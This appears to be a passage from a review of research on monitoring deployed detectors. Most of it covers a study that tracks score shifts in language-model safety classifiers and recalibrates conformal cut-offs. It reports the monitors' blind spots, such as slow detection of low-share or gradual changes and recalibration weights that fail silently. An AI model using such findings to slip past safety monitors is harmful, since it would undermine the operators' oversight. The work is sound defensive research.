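The labelling continues even after that. In the simulations, where scores were normally distributed, the best cut-off for a 5% miss rate had a false-alarm rate of about 11%. If 5% of inputs are outliers, the detector rejects about 15% of all inputs. People label those and another 17% from the random sample, which together make up almost a third of all inputs. This may be acceptable for a radiology department, but probably not for a service that receives millions of requests a day.

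Drift in the in-distribution data and changes in the outliers have different effects here than in the earlier methods, because the best cut-off depends only on the outliers' scores. Drift doesn't change the best cut-off, but people may still have to deal with more false alarms. If new kinds of outlier appear, the old cut-off may miss too many of them.

Vishwakarma and colleagues therefore also tried estimating the miss rate from only the most recent labelled outliers. If the estimate exceeds 5% by more than the margin, the system can discard its old labels and go back to checking every input. They tested this version on CIFAR-10 photographs. The outliers were digits, house numbers and textures for the first 50,000 inputs, and then scenes and other objects, which are harder to detect. The system adapted faster with recent labels than with all of them. The number of labels to keep must also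 be chosen, because keeping fewer lets the system detect changes sooner but widens the margin, which causes more false alarms.

### Monitoring safety classifiers for language models

Companies that run language models often use a separate classifier to screen prompts for harmful requests. The prompts change as users find new phrasings, and reliable labels may not arrive for days or weeks. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (June 2026), Leong tested whether a monitor could detect such changes from the classifier's scores alone. Leong has since corrected the study in several places.

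The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with an equal number of reference scores from the start of the stream. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

D = the largest gap, over all values s, between the share of recent scores at or below s and the share of reference scores at or below s

The monitor needs its own cut-off. Leong ran it on 50 streams of ordinary prompts, recorded the highest D in each, and took the 97th percentile of these values. With only 50 streams, this cut-off depends on the two or three highest values.

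Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different collection. Leong tested four classifiers, two with 86 million parameters and two with 8 or 9 billion, on five kinds of change, including paraphrased prompts, mixed languages and collections of real attempts to get around safety rules. Each combination was run with 20 random seeds and two window sizes, for a total of 800 tests.

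The monitor passed 86.8% of the tests, each of which required it to raise its first alarm after the change and none on a matching stream without a change. It never missed a change, and every failure was due to a false alarm, either before the change or on the unchanged stream. With windows of 100 scores, the first alarm came an average of 39.7 prompts after the change. The delay varied from about 24 to 94 prompts, depending on the classifier and the kind of change.

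These tests were easier than the conditions a real service would face. The new prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts were harmless, so the monitor detected a sudden increase in harmful prompts. The tests don't show whether it would detect a gradual change in harmless prompts or a classifier that had become less accurate. One of the five collections placed harmful passages inside long harmless texts, but the test program cut each text after 1,000 characters, so two thirds of those examples contained no harmful passage.

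Harmless but more varied prompts also set off the monitor. When Leong mixed ordinary prompts with computer code, creative writing and longer conversations, one classifier's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. A developer can't tell from a change in the scores whether the new inputs are harmful, but can recalibrate the monitor on traffic typical of the service if someone first confirms that the traffic is harmless.

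A change in the prompts is harder to detect when it affects only a small share of them. In a simulation, the monitor detected most changes only once about 20% of prompts were of the new kind. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, detected a share of 4%, but only after about 930 prompts.

Leong also tested a way to recalibrate without new labels after an alarm. The method gives more weight to old calibration examples that resemble the new inputs, then recalculates the conformal cut-off from the weighted examples. To find the weights, it trains a simple classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones using the safety classifier's internal features. The goal was for the conformal sets of possible labels to contain the true label 90% of the time.

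The weights were useless for three of the four safety classifiers. Each input had between 768 and 4,096 features, and there were only a few hundred examples, so the simple classifier could separate old from new perfectly. Every old example therefore got the same minimum weight, and the recalibration changed almost nothing. The method had no built-in sign of this failure. Leong checked one classifier by randomly splitting a single set of ordinary inputs in two. The simple classifier sorted its own training examples with 94% accuracy, but its AUROC on held-out examples was only 53%.

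Reducing the features to 32 combinations raised coverage for both large classifiers on the collection of real attempts to get around safety rules, from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 combinations, the weights became useless again for both.

Leong didn't measure how other kinds of change affect coverage. Leong also didn't measure how often the system listed both "harmful" and "harmless" as possible, an answer that secures coverage without giving a decision. The weighting method assumes that only the mix of inputs changes, while similar inputs keep the same labels. In these tests every calibration example was harmless and every new example was labelled harmful, so the improvement may not carry over to ordinary drift.

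Saeed and colleagues instead set a separate cut-off for each new source when a labelled batch from it arrives, so that the error rate among the inputs their system answers is at most 10% with 90% confidence. For inputs from an unknown source, the system uses the stricter of two existing cut-offs, without a guarantee. Over 27 combinations of test set and random seed, the error rate exceeded 10% in 3 to 5 cases with their learned score and certified cut-offs, depending on the language model. It did so in 5 to 15 cases when the score was the highest class probability, with cut-offs certified in the same way. Choosing a cut-off by an input's apparent source made little difference.
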